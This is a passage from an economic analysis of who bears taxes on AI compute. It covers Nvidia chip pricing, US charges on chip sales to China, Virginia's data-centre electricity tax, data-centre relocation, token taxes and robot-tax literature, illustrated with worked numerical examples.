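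AI chips in 2026 have the long backlogs and scarce substitutes that Goolsbee associated with large price effects. His estimates may therefore fit AI chips better than the later averages for all equipment do, at least for the first few years of a tax.

The US already subsidises AI chips through bonus depreciation, which lets companies deduct the cost of equipment immediately. Ramzanali notes that this helps to fund the AI build-out. On a $100 purchase, an immediate deduction is worth about $2.90 more than five equal yearly deductions with the first taken immediately, assuming a 21% tax rate and 8% interest. If Goolsbee's range applies, $1 to $2 of that goes to chip makers and their suppliers through higher prices. Ending the immediate write-off for data centres, as Wyden proposes, would then take that $1 to $2 away from them.

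### What sets chip prices in late 2026

Companies currently want more AI chips than Nvidia can supply. Nvidia said on its November earnings call that the cloud providers it supplies are using all their Nvidia chips at full capacity, according to Eastmoney's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), a Chinese report on the call. Nvidia also said that cloud companies together have $2.5 trillion of unfilled orders, up from $2 trillion three months earlier. It added that some customers have renewed rentals of Hopper chips, an older generation, at up to twice the original price, and that rents for the newer B300 have risen by more than 60% since its launch.

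The rise in Hopper rents is good evidence that demand is setting prices. These chips are already built, so higher manufacturing costs can't explain the rise. Their owners charge more because customers are competing for a limited number of chips. A tax on renting them out would therefore come mainly out of the owners' margins, as Wyden's excise would during a shortage. Nvidia sold the chips years ago and would lose nothing on them.

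Nvidia could afford to absorb a sizeable tax on new chips. For the quarter that ended in October 2026, it reported revenue of $115.8 billion, operating income of $77.5 billion and a gross margin of 74.8%, which means each $100 of sales cost it about $25 to produce. If it absorbed a 10% tax on its $107.6 billion of data centre sales, it would lose about $10.8 billion a quarter, or 14% of its operating income.

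But Nvidia has recently been raising prices. Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026) said the increases would apply to systems shipped from early 2027. Morganbesser (2026), in *Nvidia says it's raising some prices more than 15%*, linked them to soaring memory costs. Eastmoney reports that Nvidia expects a margin of 72% to 73% in its next fiscal year, only slightly lower than now.

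A rough calculation suggests that buyers will pay more than the full increase in the cost of memory. If a $100 system goes up to $115 and the margin falls to 72.5%, its production cost rises from about $25 to about $32, and Nvidia's gross profit on it rises from about $75 to about $83. The calculation assumes that every price rises by 15% and that Nvidia keeps selling the same mix of products, so the true figures will differ.

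If Nvidia had already been charging as much as buyers would pay for its limited supply, more expensive memory wouldn't have let it charge more. The price increase therefore suggests that its price was too low to balance supply and demand, or that demand has grown since. Eastmoney reports that Nvidia charges customers uniform prices and gives priority to those whose data centres and financing are ready, which suggests that the price was too low.

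### Whether Nvidia would pay a US compute tax

The claim that Nvidia would bear a US tax on chips depends on three premises: the supply of chips is fixed, there are no untaxed buyers elsewhere, and Nvidia's price would fall. Supply is close to fixed for some months, and perhaps for a year or two where companies have already committed to production, but it isn't fixed over a decade.

The premise that Nvidia has no untaxed buyers fails if it can sell its chips abroad. If foreign customers will take any number of chips at $40,000, Nvidia has no reason to accept $36,000 from an American one. American buyers then have to pay $44,000, including the tax, or do without.

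In practice, the US buys so many chips that sending many of them abroad would lower the world price. The table shows what happens when a country taxes its buyers $4,000 per chip, in a world with a fixed supply of 10 million chips at $40,000 each. Buyers everywhere are assumed to respond equally to price, and for simplicity the figures leave out the chips that move abroad.

| | Country that buys 2% of the chips | Country that buys 60% |
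|---|---|---|
| Fall in the chip maker's price | $80 | $2,400 |
| Rise in the cost to taxed buyers, per chip | $3,920 | $1,600 |
| Tax collected | $800 million | $24 billion |
| Chip maker's loss | $800 million | $24 billion |
| Taxed buyers' loss | $784 million | $9.6 billion |
| Foreign buyers' gain | $784 million | $9.6 billion |

In both cases the chip maker loses as much as the government collects, because the lower price applies to every chip it sells worldwide. Buyers in the taxing country also lose, and buyers in other countries gain the same amount. A small country that taxed chips would make computing almost 10% more expensive at home and slightly cheaper everywhere else. If all the main chip-buying countries levied the tax together, they would avoid this. US export controls have a similar but weaker effect, because they reduce the number of foreign customers who can buy the chips.

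Nvidia's margin is large enough for it to cut its price, but in a shortage it may not have to. Suppose Nvidia charges $40,000 for a chip when it could sell the same number at $50,000. A $4,000 tax raises the cost to buyers to $44,000, but there are still more buyers than chips, so Nvidia keeps charging $40,000. The tax falls on the data centre operators that had been getting chips for less than they were worth. If one of them turns down a chip, another customer in the queue buys it.

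The premises are also doubtful for companies further back in the supply chain. Memory makers also sell to phone and computer manufacturers, and TSMC makes many kinds of processor. If a tax reduced demand from data centres, these companies could sell some of their output to other customers, which would limit how far their prices fell.

The owners of existing data centres would probably bear much of a US compute tax while chips are in short supply. Nvidia would bear more of it if the shortage eased enough to make it compete for buyers and it couldn't quickly cut production. This would be hard to check from public figures. Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, notes that Nvidia gave neither the number of Vera Rubin systems it had shipped nor their average price.

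### US charges on chips for China

The US government has tried two charges on AI chips sold to China. One applied to the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with US export limits. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* recounts that the government halted H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from selling such chips to China. The arrangement remains in dispute, and Representative Gregory Meeks said in December 2026 that Nvidia's own general counsel had considered the government's share illegal, according to EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia Counsel Considered U.S. Government's H20 Sales Share Illegal*.

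Nvidia had good reason to absorb this charge. Customers who could buy its best chips had little use for the H20, and Chinese customers could turn to domestic chips if the price rose. But no public price data show whether Nvidia absorbed it.

The other charge was a 25% tariff on the H200, a more powerful chip. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes an arrangement in which Nvidia instead sent the chips through the US on their way to China, and the government collected the tariff when they entered the US. President Trump exempted chips imported for US data centres when he imposed the tariff in January 2026, so it didn't apply to the buyers that most proposed compute taxes target.

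Unlike the H20, the H200 had customers in other countries, so Nvidia had less reason to cut its price for Chinese buyers. But Nvidia sold few H200s in China. In July 2026, US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler said that only a "very small quantity" had arrived there, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. A limited number arrived in August. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that ByteDance and Tencent each had a US licence for up to about 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China. In November, Nvidia said it would stop selling the H200 in China.

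China also restricted imports, so the low sales don't show that the tariff made the chips too expensive. With so few sales and no published prices, there is no useful evidence on who paid the tariff.

### Effects on other electricity customers

A tax that reduces computing also reduces the demand for electricity. Where power plants compete to sell electricity, the most expensive plant in use generally sets the price for all of them. If data centres use less, the most expensive plant may shut down, and the other plants then receive a lower price.

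Suppose data centres in a region use 2,000 megawatt-hours of electricity each hour and other customers use 8,000, all at $60 per megawatt-hour. The state then taxes data centres $11 per megawatt-hour, the rate Virginia charges. Data centres reduce their use to 1,800, and the price drops to $57. They now pay $68 including the tax, $8 more than before, so power plants have absorbed $3 of the $11.

The other customers save $3 on each of their 8,000 megawatt-hours, or $24,000 an hour, which is more than the $19,800 the state collects. Power plant owners bear most of the burden, losing $29,400 an hour on the electricity they still sell, while data centres lose $14,400. These numbers are invented. The savings would shrink over the years as plant owners closed old plants or built fewer new ones. Households might also have to wait for their savings, because regulators approve most household rates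 in advance.

But a tax could also raise household bills if it leads data centres to use less electricity after a utility has built power lines and substations for them. Faivre and Cen explain that when data centres use less than expected, the utility can, with the regulator's approval, recover the cost from its other customers.

Ohio's utility regulator has tried to protect households from this by requiring large data centres to pay for at least 85% of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years. A data centre that reserves 100 megawatts and uses only 75 still has to pay for 85. Critics say the protection has flaws. Faivre and Cen suggest that taxing reserved capacity instead of electricity use could encourage data centres to keep their demand steadier and more predictable.

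Some evidence suggests that data centres raise local electricity bills. AEP Ohio, a utility in a region with many data centres, told residential customers to expect their bills to rise by $27 in June 2025, partly because of growing demand from data centres. That figure doesn't show how much bills would fall if a tax slowed the growth in demand. No one has yet measured the effect of a data centre tax on other customers' electricity prices.

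## When data centres and AI services can move elsewhere

A chip maker can avoid the effect of an American tax by selling to foreign customers. A data centre operator may be able to avoid one by building abroad. Economists have a standard argument about who bears a tax on capital (buildings, machines and other equipment) when investors can take their money elsewhere:

- Investors can earn a certain return in the rest of the world and won't accept less.
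- If one place taxes capital, they invest less there, until what remains earns enough to cover both the tax and the return available elsewhere.
- Workers and land stay where they are.
- So workers and landowners bear the tax, through lower wages and rents.

### Wages in a small open economy

In a simple example, a small country produces $100 billion of goods and services a year. Its output is proportional to K^(1/3)L^(2/3), where K is capital and L is a fixed amount of labour. If markets are competitive, owners of capital receive a third of output, or $33.3 billion, and workers receive two-thirds, or $66.7 billion. If investors require a return of 10% a year, the country has $333 billion of capital.

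The government then charges an annual tax of 1% of the value of all capital. Investors still require 10% after tax, so capital has to earn 11% before tax. The return on an extra dollar of capital is proportional to K^(−2/3), so K has to fall by 13.3% for the return to rise by a tenth. Wages are proportional to K^(1/3), so they fall by 4.7%.

Workers lose $3.1 billion a year, or 3.1% of the country's initial output, but the government collects only $2.9 billion. Investors lose nothing, because the $44 billion they withdrew earns 10% elsewhere. Even if the government gave all the revenue to workers, they would still be about $200 million a year worse off.

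Arnold Harberger reached almost the opposite conclusion in *The Incidence of the Corporation Income Tax* (1962). In his model, capital can't leave the country but can move from companies that owe the tax to other businesses, such as farms and rental housing. This lowers returns on the untaxed investments too, so all owners of capital earn less. With the elasticities Harberger thought plausible for the US, they bore close to the whole tax.

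The same happens in the small country if its $333 billion of capital can't leave. The capital still earns 10% before tax but 9% after. Investors lose $3.3 billion, the government collects $3.3 billion and wages stay the same.

### When many countries tax together

Most real cases fall between these two. The table shows what happens when a group of countries charges the 1% tax and the rest of the world doesn't. It assumes that every country has the same production formula and that the world's total capital is fixed.

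| Share of the world economy that charges the tax | Investors' return after tax, everywhere | Wages in taxing countries | Wages elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to zero | 10.0% | −4.7% | No change |
| A tenth | 9.9% | −4.3% | +0.5% |
| Half | 9.5% | −2.6% | +2.4% |
| All of it | 9.0% | No change | – |

The more countries adopt the tax, the less capital can escape it and the more of it investors bear. Countries that stay out gain from the capital that arrives, so each has a reason to let others go first. Even a worldwide tax could, over decades, lead people to save less, which would lower wages.

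These figures are for a tax on all capital. If every country taxed only data centres, investors could still move their money into factories or housing. They would build fewer data centres until computing became expensive enough to cover the tax, so customers would bear much of it. Returns on all the world's capital would fall slightly.

### How easily data centres can move

A data centre operator can't move its building or grid connection, but it can ship its chips to another site if that site has enough power to run them. It can also stop replacing outdated chips, so an existing data centre is more likely to decline over several years than to close at once.

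Planned data centres are much more mobile. According to JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by the state legislature's audit commission, companies look for power, large flat sites, fibre connections and nearby customers. They typically compare costs over 15 to 20 years when choosing a location, and a building then takes 12 to 18 months to construct.

Distance from customers matters less for AI than for some other computing. A signal in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a data centre 2,000 kilometres away adds about 20 milliseconds to a round trip. A chatbot user who waits several seconds for an answer won't notice. No customer is waiting while a model is trained, and JLARC thinks remote rural areas could compete for this work.

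Power is harder to find. Virginia's data centres used about 5,050 megawatts in 2024, according to News From The States, while Dominion, the state's largest utility, had requests from large customers for 70,000 megawatts by the end of 2025. Many of these projects will probably never be built. But if even a tenth are serious, plenty of customers would take over a grid connection that another company gives up.

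Companies that want to leave the US face other obstacles too. They may need export licences for advanced chips, depending on the destination. They also have to protect their models from theft, and some government customers require their data to stay in the country.

ITIF argues that a US compute tax would send investment abroad. It notes that AI companies are already looking at sites in Brazil and Mexico, and that the United Arab Emirates wants to become a data centre hub. The companies are partly reacting to local opposition in the US, so their search shows they can consider other countries, but it doesn't show how strongly they would respond to a tax.

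The delay from building abroad may cost a company more than the tax. Suppose a planned US data centre would have receipts of $500 million a year and owe $15 million a year under a 3% version of Wyden's excise. If building it abroad means opening a year later and losing $100 million of profit, the company would need almost seven years of tax savings to recover that loss. The calculation changes if a foreign site is ready sooner.

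In *Will Robots Agree to Pay Taxes?*, Bogenschneider rejects the general claim that capital moves away from taxes. He points out that rich countries with a lot of capital tend to have high tax rates, and that deductions for investment are worth more where rates are high. But rich countries also have skilled workers, reliable courts and large markets, and they might attract even more capital with lower taxes. His point about deductions applies to taxes on profits, but not to a tax on electricity or computing time, which comes with no deduction for building the data centre.

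### Who depends on a local data centre

In the small-country model, workers earn less because they have less equipment to work with. This makes sense for a factory, but an accountant in Virginia can use an AI model that runs in Ohio, so she keeps her tools even if a data centre leaves her state.

Data centre workers depend on the centre's location, but there are few of them. Industry representatives told JLARC that a typical 250,000-square-foot building has about 50 full-time workers. If the building uses 40 megawatts on average, a tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost the operator $3.9 million a year. Even if every worker accepted a $10,000 pay cut, the operator would recover only $500,000.

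Construction workers have more to lose. Building a data centre takes about 1,500 people on site at the busiest stage. JLARC estimates that the industry supports 74,000 jobs and $5.5 billion of labour income a year in Virginia, mostly through construction. If a tax led companies to build elsewhere, some of these workers would have to travel, change trades or accept lower pay.

Landowners can bear a state's tax on data centres because they can't move their land when operators leave. Suppose a Virginia site saves an operator $3 million a year compared with the best site in another state. Operators competing for it will pay up to $3 million a year more in rent. If Virginia adds a tax of $2 million a year, they will pay at most $1 million more, so the landowner bears the tax. If the tax were $4 million a year, operators would go elsewhere unless the landowner charged at least $1 million a year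 less than the owner of the best rival site.

Residents also depend on the taxes that data centres pay to local governments. In five Virginia localities with established data centre industries, these taxes made up from less than 1% to 31% of local revenue. Sowers (2026) reports in *Virginia pushes back on data centers* that Loudoun County expects $1.3 billion from them this year. If a state tax drove data centres out of such a county, its residents would have to pay more tax or accept fewer services.

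### Evidence from tax breaks and mining bans

Virginia has exempted large data centres from sales tax on computers and other equipment since 2010. Studies of such exemptions give some idea of how much taxes affect where companies build, because ending an exemption has the same effect as adding a tax.

Estimates of how much data centre activity depends on state tax exemptions differ widely. George Mason University's *Data Center Academic Report* (2022) cites a 2019 JLARC analysis that attributed 90% of Virginia's data centre activity to the state's exemption. A State of Georgia study estimated that 30% of data centre construction there depended on Georgia's exemption and that the other 70% would have happened without it. Georgia's previous study, in 2022, had assumed that 90% depended on it.

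Even 30% is a strong response. If an exemption lowers the total cost of a data centre by 5%, and ending it would prevent 30% of construction, each 1% increase in cost prevents about 6% of construction. If ending it would prevent 90%, each 1% increase prevents about 18%. Companies respond this strongly partly because they have many alternatives: at least 38 states offer tax incentives for data centres, according to the Washington State Legislature's *2026 tax preference review* (2026). The response would be weaker if many states ended their exemptions together.

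Data centre companies told JLARC that the exemption matters when they choose a location, but they have an interest in saying so, since about 90% of the industry in Virginia uses it.

A newer JLARC estimate suggests the exemption is expensive for the state. Potomac Local News' *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1* (2026) reports that companies saved an average of $811.5 million a year from fiscal 2021 to 2025. The business activity the exemption attracted generated $179.4 million a year in state taxes, or 22 cents per dollar. An earlier JLARC figure, reported in Cardinal News' *A state study found that data center tax break was Virginia's 2nd* (2026), was 48 cents. The 22-cent figure leaves out local taxes. Taxpayers across Virginia bear the cost of the exemption, but part of the benefit goes to places like Loudoun County through those local taxes.

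In Washington State's three most urban counties, data centre companies saved an estimated $42.4 million in tax between 2023 and 2026. They reported adding 53 permanent jobs with family-level wages and supporting nearly 300 temporary construction jobs. That is $800,000 in tax savings per permanent job, although the data centres also paid more property tax after upgrading their buildings.

Cryptocurrency mining shows how fast computing can move when little ties it to a place. China banned mining in 2021. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of Bitcoin mining fell from 44% in May to zero in July, while the US share rose from 17% in April to 35% in August. The Centre's later estimates put China back at about a fifth, because some miners had continued in secret. Kazakhstan, which had taken in many of the departing miners, began charging them extra for electricity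 in 2022. But it was also short of power and had cut off many miners, so it's hard to isolate the charge's effect.

AI data centres would probably move more slowly than cryptocurrency miners did. A miner has no customers to serve and can run its machines in a shipping container next to any cheap source of power, while AI companies need large groups of connected chips with elaborate cooling. The miners also faced a ban, which is a much stronger reason to leave than a tax of a few percent.

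### Virginia's tax on data centre electricity

Virginia is a natural place to test these arguments. Northern Virginia had 13% of the world's reported data centre capacity in 2024, more than any other market. In 2026, the state introduced a tax on the electricity that data centres use but kept their sales tax exemption.

The tax came out of a budget dispute among Democrats. Senate Democrats wanted to repeal the exemption, which had grown to nearly $2 billion a year. Aton's *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers* (2026) reports that Governor Abigail Spanberger and House Democrats objected that repeal would amount to breaking a contract and could hurt the state's business climate. The dispute threatened to cause Virginia's first government shutdown. Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026) reported that in mid-June the Senate suggested a fee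 linked to data centres' diesel generators instead. A few days later, the two chambers' leaders agreed on the electricity tax, and Spanberger signed the budget on 30 June.

The Virginia General Assembly's *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) sets a rate of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour from July 2026 through June 2028. It also covers electricity that a data centre generates for itself, so operators can't avoid the tax by installing their own gas turbines. If several companies share a data centre, whoever is responsible for the utility account owes the tax on electricity from the grid. Whether a landlord can charge its tenants for the tax depends on their leases.

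The state expects $600 million a year and can keep no more than that. It refunds anything above the cap, minus administrative costs, in proportion to what each operator paid. At 1.1 cents, data centres reach the cap if they use about 6,200 megawatts on average.

Because of the cap, a company that leaves can raise the effective tax rate for those that stay. Suppose data centres use 8,000 megawatts on average. They pay $771 million and get $171 million back, so the state keeps $600 million and the effective rate is 0.86 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a company that uses 1,000 megawatts then leaves, the state still keeps $600 million, but the others get smaller refunds and their effective rate rises to 0.98 cents.

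The electricity tax is small compared with the sales tax exemption. Take a $40,000 chip that uses 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling. Its owner pays about $290 in electricity tax over two years, while the exemption saves $2,400 at a 6% sales tax rate. If the chip rents for $3 an hour, the electricity tax is 1.65 cents an hour, or about half a percent of the rental price.

A company that compares costs over 15 or 20 years has little reason to avoid Virginia because of a two-year tax of this size, unless it expects the state to extend or increase the tax. In the short run, operators probably bear most of the tax, though some tenants bear it through their leases. Operators would also probably bear most of Wyden's excise during a shortage.

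The tax brought in about $26 million for July and August, compared with the roughly $100 million expected (Scott, 2026, *New tax on data center power consumption takes effect slowly*). Officials were still "optimistic" about reaching $600 million a year (Kutner, 2026, *Spanberger's new data center energy consumption tax nets $25 million*).

Relocation probably doesn't explain the shortfall. The $26 million corresponds to average use of about 1,600 megawatts, less than a third of the industry's estimated use in 2024. Companies couldn't have moved the rest in two months, so late or incomplete payments are a more likely cause.

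The tax's effect on construction will be hard to isolate. Aton (2026) reports in *Virginia to offload more grid costs onto data centers* that in August regulators ordered Dominion to charge data centres more for transmission lines, shifting hundreds of millions of dollars in costs away from the public. A company that builds elsewhere in 2027 could be responding to the tax or to the higher transmission charges.

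The industry's threat to leave has also weakened. Aton writes that other states have begun to consider restrictions or bans on new data centres, which persuaded Virginia's Senate Democrats that they had leverage. In Texas, the projected cost of a similar exemption has risen from $14.6 million for 2014–15 to $3.3 billion for 2028–29, according to the Texas Senate Committee on Finance's *Minutes* (2026). Warner and Thornton (2026), in *Texas Data Center Tax Exemption Faces Serious Legislative Risk*, expect the exemption to be a major target in the state's 2027 session. If several large states raise taxes at about the same time, a company gains less by moving between them, even if the states have no agreement.

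### Taxing computing where the customer is

Virginia's tax is source-based, meaning it applies where production takes place. A destination-based tax applies where the customer is. The table compares a source-based US compute tax with a destination-based US token tax.

| Data centre | Customer | Source-based compute tax | Destination-based token tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | US | Due | Due |
| US | France | Due | Not due |
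| Mexico | US | Not due | Due |

A developer can save money under the compute tax by serving its American customers from Mexico. It owes the same token tax wherever it puts its data centres, so workers and landowners near US data centres don't lose out to foreign sites. American customers and the companies that sell to them share the burden of the token tax, and the split depends on how much of it the companies pass on in higher prices.

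Irwin and colleagues favour the destination-based approach partly for this reason. They also discuss the objection that a token tax would lead AI companies to move their headquarters to lower-tax countries, and cite evidence that innovative firms respond to tax rates. But that evidence concerns personal and corporate income taxes, whereas a company that moves its headquarters from California to Singapore still owes a destination-based tax on every sale to an American.

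Some proposals combine the two approaches. Wyden's excise is mainly source-based, but Route Fifty's *Senate Finance panel's top Dem proposes excise tax on new data centers* (2026) describes a backup tax for data centres in space. If a company labelled an orbiting data centre as non-American to avoid the excise, the government would tax US customers' payments to it.

### Foreign providers and self-hosted models

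A token tax would help foreign AI providers, as critics say it does, if it applied only to domestic companies. Suppose American developers sell a million tokens for $10 and owe a $1 tax, which they pass on in full by raising the price to $11. A foreign rival that owes nothing can charge $10.50 and take their customers. Those customers pay 50 cents more than before, the rival keeps the 50 cents, and the government collects nothing on those sales.

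The usual proposal is to tax imports when they are sold. European countries already require foreign companies to charge value-added tax on digital services they sell to consumers. A government could apply a token tax the same way, and large foreign developers would have good reason to comply because they want to keep doing business in the country.

Enforcement would be weaker for small foreign sellers. Irwin and colleagues want cloud companies to check how many tokens AI developers process, but a government can't easily require this of a cloud company with no business in its country. The proposal would also exempt AI companies with revenue below a threshold, which would help small domestic developers but leave small foreign ones untaxed too.

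Businesses can import work done with AI instead of importing tokens. An American insurer could hire a contractor in India that uses AI there to process claims. A US tax on token sales would not cover the contractor's AI use, because the insurer would be buying claims handling. This problem mostly disappears if the tax applies only to final consumers, because the insurer would owe nothing on its own token purchases either.

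Even if a token tax covers imports, it misses companies that run open-weight models on their own computers, because they buy no tokens and there is no sale to tax. Suppose the insurer spends $5 million a year on tokens and could run an open model itself for $5.2 million. A 10% tax raises its token bill to $5.5 million, so it switches to the open model. It then spends $200,000 a year more than it did before the tax, and the government collects nothing from the tax.

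Irwin and colleagues treat the movement of data centres and AI services elsewhere as an unsolved problem. They suggest research into an international registry of advanced chips and into hardware that can report how companies use it. Both would require much more monitoring than an ordinary sales tax.

A source-based tax handles some of these cases better. If the insurer runs the model in a large data centre in Virginia, the electricity tax applies whether or not anybody sells the tokens. The law covers only facilities with equipment for at least one megawatt of power and cooling, so a few servers in an office would not be taxed. The insurer could also run the model on rented computers abroad, which would avoid both Virginia's tax and a tax limited to token sales. Irwin and colleagues are open to combining a token tax with a tax on computing operations. This would leave fewer gaps, but it would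 tax some AI services twice unless companies could subtract one tax from the other.

### Retaliation and agreements between countries

Countries have less need to coordinate destination-based taxes, because few customers will move abroad to get cheaper tokens. The main obstacle is political, since most leading AI developers are American and a foreign token tax would often apply to sales by US companies. Irwin and colleagues point to the precedent of digital services taxes, which led the US to threaten tariffs against countries that refused to withdraw them.

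They suggest that groups of countries adopt token taxes together, since the US would find a coordinated tax harder to block. They cite the European Union, which used its large market to bring in privacy and AI rules despite American opposition. If the US responded with tariffs, part of the cost of a token tax would fall on companies and workers in the taxing countries' export industries, such as car making, which may have nothing to do with AI.

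The US has both large data centres and a large share of the customers, so it could raise revenue by taxing either computing or tokens. But if it taxes computing while other countries tax tokens, an American developer that serves French customers from Virginia would owe tax in both the US and France. The developer could avoid the American tax by serving those customers from a data centre in a country that doesn't tax computing.

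## When the taxed machine replaces workers

In the small-country example, a tax on capital lowered wages because it left workers with less equipment. The effect can be the opposite for a claims handler whose employer is thinking of replacing her with AI. Because the AI would do her job, a tax that makes it more expensive can raise her pay, and somebody else then bears the burden.

### A 5% machine tax in numbers

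Suppose a machine does routine office work exactly as well as a routine worker, and either one costs an employer $40,000 a year. Investigators, managers and other workers do the rest of the work. Output is proportional to (R + M)^(1/4)N^(3/4), where R is routine labour, M is machines and N is other labour. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, trace this kind of formula to a 2003 paper by Autor, Levy and Murnane.

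In this example, the number of workers is fixed, and machine makers will supply any number of machines at $40,000 each. A 5% tax raises the cost of a machine to $42,000. Employers then compete for routine workers until their pay also reaches $42,000, a 5% raise.

Routine work makes up a quarter of employers' costs, so this adds about 1.25% to the total. If employers sell at world prices, they can't pass the increase on to customers. They use fewer machines, which leaves investigators and managers with less routine help and makes them less productive. Their pay has to fall by about 1.7% to bring costs back down, or 1.6% in the exact calculation below.

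| | Before the tax | After the tax |
|---|---|---|
| Pay of routine workers | $15.00 billion | $15.75 billion |
| Pay of other workers | $75.00 billion | $73.79 billion |
| Received by machine makers | $10.00 billion | $8.43 billion |
| Tax collected | – | $0.42 billion |

Machine makers sell 16% fewer machines but lose nothing, because they can earn as much by making something else. Other workers lose $1.21 billion, almost three times what the government collects, and most of that money goes to routine workers as higher pay. Workers as a group lose $460 million, so the usual result that taxing capital hurts workers still holds on average, and the only workers who gain are the routine workers whom the machines replace.

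Routine workers gain less if machines are scarce. If sellers of chips and AI services cut their prices by 3% to absorb part of the tax, employers pay only about 2% more than before, and routine workers' pay rises by 2% instead of 5%.

A tax also does little for these workers if AI is rapidly getting cheaper. Jackson and Kanik find that the pay of workers whom AI can replace follows the price of AI, however many such workers there are. If that price halved every year, a 5% tax would delay the fall in their pay by about 26 days.

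### The displacement and productivity effects

Automation reduces the demand for labour when a machine takes over work that people did. Economists call this the displacement effect. Automation also creates work through the productivity effect, because it makes products cheaper and customers then buy more of them or spend the savings on something else.

Suppose an insurance policy requires $50 of claims processing and $50 of investigation, all done by people. A machine then takes over the processing, and the insurer passes on all its savings to customers. It now needs half as much labour per policy, so it has to sell twice as many policies to employ as many people as before.

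If the machine costs $5 per policy, the price falls from $100 to $55. Sales double if the elasticity of demand is about 1.2, which is possible. Even if they don't double, each customer has $45 more to spend elsewhere. But if the machine costs $49, the price falls only to $99, and sales would double only with an implausibly high elasticity of about 69, so the displacement effect clearly dominates.

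Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation?*, call the second case "so-so automation". It is common at the margin, because companies keep automating until the next machine is barely cheaper than the worker it replaces.

A small tax mainly discourages automation that saves little money. A 5% tax raises the cost of the $49 machine to $51.45, which is more than the $50 per policy that claims handlers cost, so the insurer keeps them and gives up savings of only $1 per policy. The $5 machine goes up to $5.25, so the insurer still buys it and the tax saves no claims handler's job. Customers or other workers bear the extra 25 cents.

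### Robot taxes to reduce inequality

The production efficiency result, under which governments shouldn't tax business inputs, assumes that a government can tax different kinds of workers at different rates. In practice, income taxes depend on how much people earn, and a government can't easily tax a manager more than a claims handler with the same income. Several economists have asked whether a robot tax could make up for this limitation.

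*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) models an economy in which robots replace routine workers and make non-routine workers more productive. Suppose routine workers earn $20 an hour, non-routine workers $40, and the government pays a benefit to people who earn $40,000 a year or less. A routine worker reaches $40,000 in 2,000 hours and a non-routine worker in 1,000, so some non-routine workers may cut their hours to get the benefit. To prevent that, the government has to keep the benefit small. A robot tax narrows the gap in hourly pay, which makes cutting hours less attractive and allows a larger benefit.

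In the 2020 version of their paper, the best robot tax is 5.1% in the decade that starts in 2018, 2.2% in the next decade, 0.6% in the one after that, and then zero. They estimate that the US tax system already taxed robots at an effective rate of 1.8% after a 2017 reform. The tax helps people who chose routine work before robots became cheap and can no longer switch. Younger people can choose other careers, and a tax that raised routine pay would give them less reason to do so. The government also has to commit to ending the tax, since in every later decade it would be tempted to help that decade's routine workers.

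Phasing out the tax makes sense if young people can train for work that machines don't do. If AI learns non-routine jobs about as fast as people can train for them, the case for phasing it out is much weaker.

Thuemmel (2018), in *Optimal Taxation of Robots*, adds a third group, manual workers such as cleaners, who earn less than routine workers. Taxing robots raises routine pay, which narrows the gap with highly paid cognitive workers but widens the gap with manual workers, so the best policy could be a tax or a subsidy. With US data, Thuemmel finds a best rate of 1.8% if nobody can change occupation and 0.86% if people can. The tax is less effective when people can switch because higher routine pay draws more of them into routine work, which pushes the pay back down. The welfare gain is only $21.14 per person per year without switching and $9.22 with it. As robots get cheaper, the best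 rate approaches zero, and Thuemmel concludes that the case for a robot tax isn't strong.

Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, start from measured effects of robots on wages at different income levels, which lets them avoid most assumptions about how robots and people divide up the work. They pair a robot tax with changes in income tax that keep each income level as well off as before, and find that the government has money left over, up to a point. This is because the robot tax narrows the pay gap, so income taxes can redistribute less and discourage work less.

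Their April 2022 manuscript puts the best tax on robots between 3.78% and 6.42%. Dizikes (2022), *Should we tax robots?*, an MIT News article about the published paper, gives a range of 1% to 3.7%. The best rate depends on how much each dollar spent on robots changes wages. Robots affected US wages about as much as Chinese imports did, but they are a much smaller part of the economy, so the best tax on robots is higher than the best tariff. Costinot told MIT News that once an economy has plenty of robots, adding one more affects inequality less. The best tax can therefore fall even while inequality rises.

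All three studies also find low rates because income taxes and transfers already do most of the redistribution. A robot tax adds only a little, and it makes production more expensive. The rates might be higher for AI if it changes wages more per dollar spent than robots do. Thuemmel's study and Costinot and Werning's both use data on industrial robots in the US between 1990 and 2007, which is weak evidence about software that drafts contracts.

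### Automation taxes for efficiency

Acemoglu and colleagues leave inequality aside and argue that the US tax system causes too much automation. They estimate that the effective tax rate on labour is 25.5% to 33.5%, while the rate on software and equipment was about 10% in the 2010s and about 5% after the 2017 reform. In their model, the best rates would be 16% on labour and 27% on capital, with labour taxed less because other problems in the job market already keep employment too low.

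If the government could set the tax rates on both labor and capital, it would have no reason to tax automation separately. If it can't, Acemoglu and colleagues prefer a tax on automation to a higher tax on all capital. A tax on all capital would also discourage investment that displaces nobody, such as an insurer buying faster computers for work it automated years ago. That investment makes the insurer's policies cheaper, and it may need more investigators. Acemoglu and colleagues would therefore tax only machines doing work in which people still have a comparative advantage.

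A conference draft of *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* estimates that a 12.85% automation tax would raise employment by 1.35%. A 15.62% automation tax, combined with a cut in the general capital tax from 10% to 8.89%, would raise it by 1.75%. A later version of the paper lowers the range of estimated employment gains from such partial reforms from 1.35–2.31% to 1.14–1.96%.

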